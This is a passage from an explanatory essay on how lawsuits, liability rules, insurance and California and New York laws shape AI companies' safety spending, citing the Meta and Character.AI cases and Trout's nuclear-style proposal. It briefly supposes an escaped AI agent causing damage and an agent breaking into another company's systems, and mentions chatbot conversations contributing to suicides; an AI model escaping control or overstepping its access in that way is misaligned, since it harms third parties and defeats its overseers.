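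Meta's case shows that a settlement can go further than a court could. Meta has now accepted default time limits and night-time blocks, although the same federal judge ruled in 2023, in related suits by families and schools, that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of these features.

### Harms that courts reach and harms they miss

A lawsuit works best when an identifiable person has suffered a large loss and records show how it happened. A death after months of saved chatbot conversations meets those conditions, though it may still be unclear whether the chatbot caused it. If millions of people each become slightly more dependent on a chatbot, the total harm may be greater, but hardly anyone has reason to sue. In a catastrophe, everyone may know which company is responsible, but it cannot pay for the damage.

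The invented figures below illustrate how much this matters. The last column assumes, as in the earlier model, that doubling the safety budget halves the harm.

| Harm | Chance that the company pays | Share of the loss it pays | Cost to the company per dollar of harm | Safety spending, compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A death after recorded conversations | 50% | 50% | 25 cents | 50% |
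| Slight dependence among millions of users | 1% | 50% | 0.5 cents | 7% |
| A $2 trillion catastrophe at a company that can pay $200 billion | 100% | 10% | 10 cents | 32% |

Fines per violation can improve the incentives in the second row of the table. For catastrophes, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose an escaped agent does $2 million of damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing the $2 trillion catastrophe in the table. The company could have paid only $200 billion of that, so it exposed others to an expected uncompensated loss of $1.8 billion. Under Weil's approach, a court could add that sum to the $2 million. This would be difficult in practice because nobody knows how to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance.

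### Negligence or strict liability?

Strict liability, under which even a careful company pays for the harm it causes, fails in different circumstances from negligence. In the earlier model, when safeguards did not reduce revenue, the best safety budget was $10 million a year, which left $10 million of harm. The table shows what a company would choose if it considered only its own costs, and if a negligent company paid for all the harm it caused, not just the part that better care would have prevented.

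| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Courts make no mistakes | Spends $10 million, leaves $10 million of harm | Spends $10 million, leaves $10 million of harm |
| Courts think a $5 million budget is reasonable | Spends $5 million, leaves $20 million of harm | Spends $10 million, leaves $10 million of harm |
| Victims recover only a third of their losses | Spends $10 million, leaves $10 million of harm | Spends $5.8 million, leaves $17.3 million of harm |

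Under negligence, a company takes only as much care as the court considers reasonable, because spending more would not reduce what it owes. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company owes damages however much care it took, so the court does not need to know what a safeguard costs. That is a considerable advantage when only the company knows how many subscribers it lost by adding a filter.

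Underpayment weakens strict liability more than it weakens negligence. If victims recover only a third of their losses, a strictly liable company ignores the other two-thirds. Under negligence, the company owes nothing if it spends $10 million on being careful. Its cheapest careless option costs about $11.5 million in safeguards and damages, so it still prefers to be careful.

Another weakness of negligence is that a careful company pays for its safeguards but not for the $10 million of harm that remains. If its service is worth $15 million a year, the company will run it at a profit, even though the service costs society $20 million. Under strict liability, the company would close the service or make it safer.

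The best argument against strict liability for chatbots is that a company pays for the people it hurts but earns nothing for many of those it helps. Imagine that a chatbot's conversations with suicidal users contribute to ten deaths a year and prevent 30. A strictly liable company would pay for the ten, and its cheapest course would be to end every such conversation, which would lead to 20 more deaths a year. A court applying a negligence rule could take the 30 into account and ask whether the company could have cheaply prevented some of the ten.

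Strict liability is much better suited to an agent that breaks into another company's systems, because the victim gains nothing from the agent and the developer is usually the only one who could have contained it.

### A model from nuclear power

In a 2024 paper on the nuclear industry, Trout proposed limited, strict and exclusive liability for the developers of the most capable AI models. It would apply to events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. Limited liability caps what the developer pays, and exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, not from its suppliers or customers. Developers would also have to carry insurance.

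American nuclear operators have worked under a similar arrangement since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. They buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the country's operators contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. AI companies can cite a careless competitor as a reason not to slow down, but under a shared scheme they would help pay for that competitor's accident.

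The cap is harder to defend. It makes the risk easier to insure, but a $16 billion limit would cover less than 1% of a $2 trillion catastrophe, and OpenAI alone had about eight times that limit on its balance sheet. Exclusive liability also gives a business less reason to take precautions when it connects an AI agent to a power grid. Nuclear operators need a government licence to build a reactor, so liability has never been the main restraint on them. Trout's paper likewise presents liability and insurance as additions to regulation, not substitutes for it.

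### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers can counteract it by inspecting the companies they insure, requiring safeguards, charging riskier companies more and covering only part of each loss. Some insurers also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules.

Whether insurance improves safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium and on what the company stood to lose without coverage. For example, a safeguard might cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

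| What the safeguard saves the company each year | No insurance | Full cover at a flat price | Full cover, priced by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $50 million in assets | $25,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Company that could pay $1 billion | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |

Accurately priced insurance makes the start-up's financial incentive to buy the safeguard 20 times as large. It doesn't increase the larger company's incentive unless the insurer understands the danger better than the company does. If the premium is the same whether or not a company takes precautions, both companies lose their financial reason to be careful.

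Trout finds examples of both outcomes in other industries. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and audited their policyholders. Others have underpriced their policies to win business, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout thinks insurance is most likely to improve safety where an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people who are not customers, and sees less scope for improvement with ordinary product accidents.

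For AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. A single insurer would not have to underprice risk to keep customers, and could recover the cost of studying dangers that affect every developer. The law would require cover only for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A company could not meet this requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because it would then be insuring itself. Trout works for an AI insurer, which is a reason for some caution about a proposal to make insurance compulsory, but Trout also argues that a broad and shallow requirement would be worse.

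Such an insurer is unlikely to emerge without a legal requirement. In late 2025 W. R. Berkley and other American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude many AI risks from their policies. An exclusion shows a business that the insurer considers a risk hard to price, and may lead it to use AI more cautiously. But no insurer will then inspect the business, and victims may go unpaid.

### What California and New York require

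Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, and their rules bind all competitors at once. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar.

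| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company | The company |

These laws make voluntary promises enforceable, but they let each company decide what to promise. Neither requires a government licence before a release. A company in California can weaken its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its commitment to stop, though it would have had to explain the change publicly, as it did. The fines are also small for a company like OpenAI, which earns $1 million about every 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate.

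California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so separate suicides do not qualify, however many there are. Another California law, on companion chatbots, has also been in force since January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

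### Side effects on size and silence

Fixed legal costs favour large companies. If audits, lawyers and insurance cost $20 million a year, a company with 100 million users pays 20 cents per user, while one with a million users pays $20. California's revenue threshold spares small developers these costs, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Meta's settlement instead provides for monitoring new competitors, and a new app can disrupt the arrangement once it has at least five million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months.

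Meta's case may also make companies more reluctant to record known risks in writing. EPIC, an American privacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, obtained through the court process. Mandatory risk assessments are a partial remedy because they force companies to create a record. Letting regulators see the results before anyone sues would also help, although a company that expects every figure to reach a jury may still choose its questions carefully.

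### Did companies change after being sued?

The clearest example is Character.AI, which announced new protections for minors when Garcia sued in October 2024. A year later, it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The company said these users made up less than a tenth of its audience, so it gave up some business before any jury had found it liable. But the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots the month before this announcement, and senators were proposing to outlaw them for minors. Garcia's suit probably contributed to the decision, but nobody can say how much.

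Meta took longer, introducing restricted accounts for teenagers in 2024, about a year after the states sued, and accepting a court-enforced daily limit only once the trial had begun. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix that this was "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, thinks AI developers are "not going to have 5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy".

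In its reply to the states, OpenAI cites the parental controls it introduced after the Raine lawsuit, but the controls' alerts failed on the new accounts that Common Sense Media tested. A company facing the threat of a lawsuit has more reason to install safeguards it can describe to a judge than to find out whether they work. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified against it, wants settlements to require a measurable fall in harm and says the level of harm "must be independently measured". Independent measurement would make it riskier for a company to rely on a safeguard that fails.
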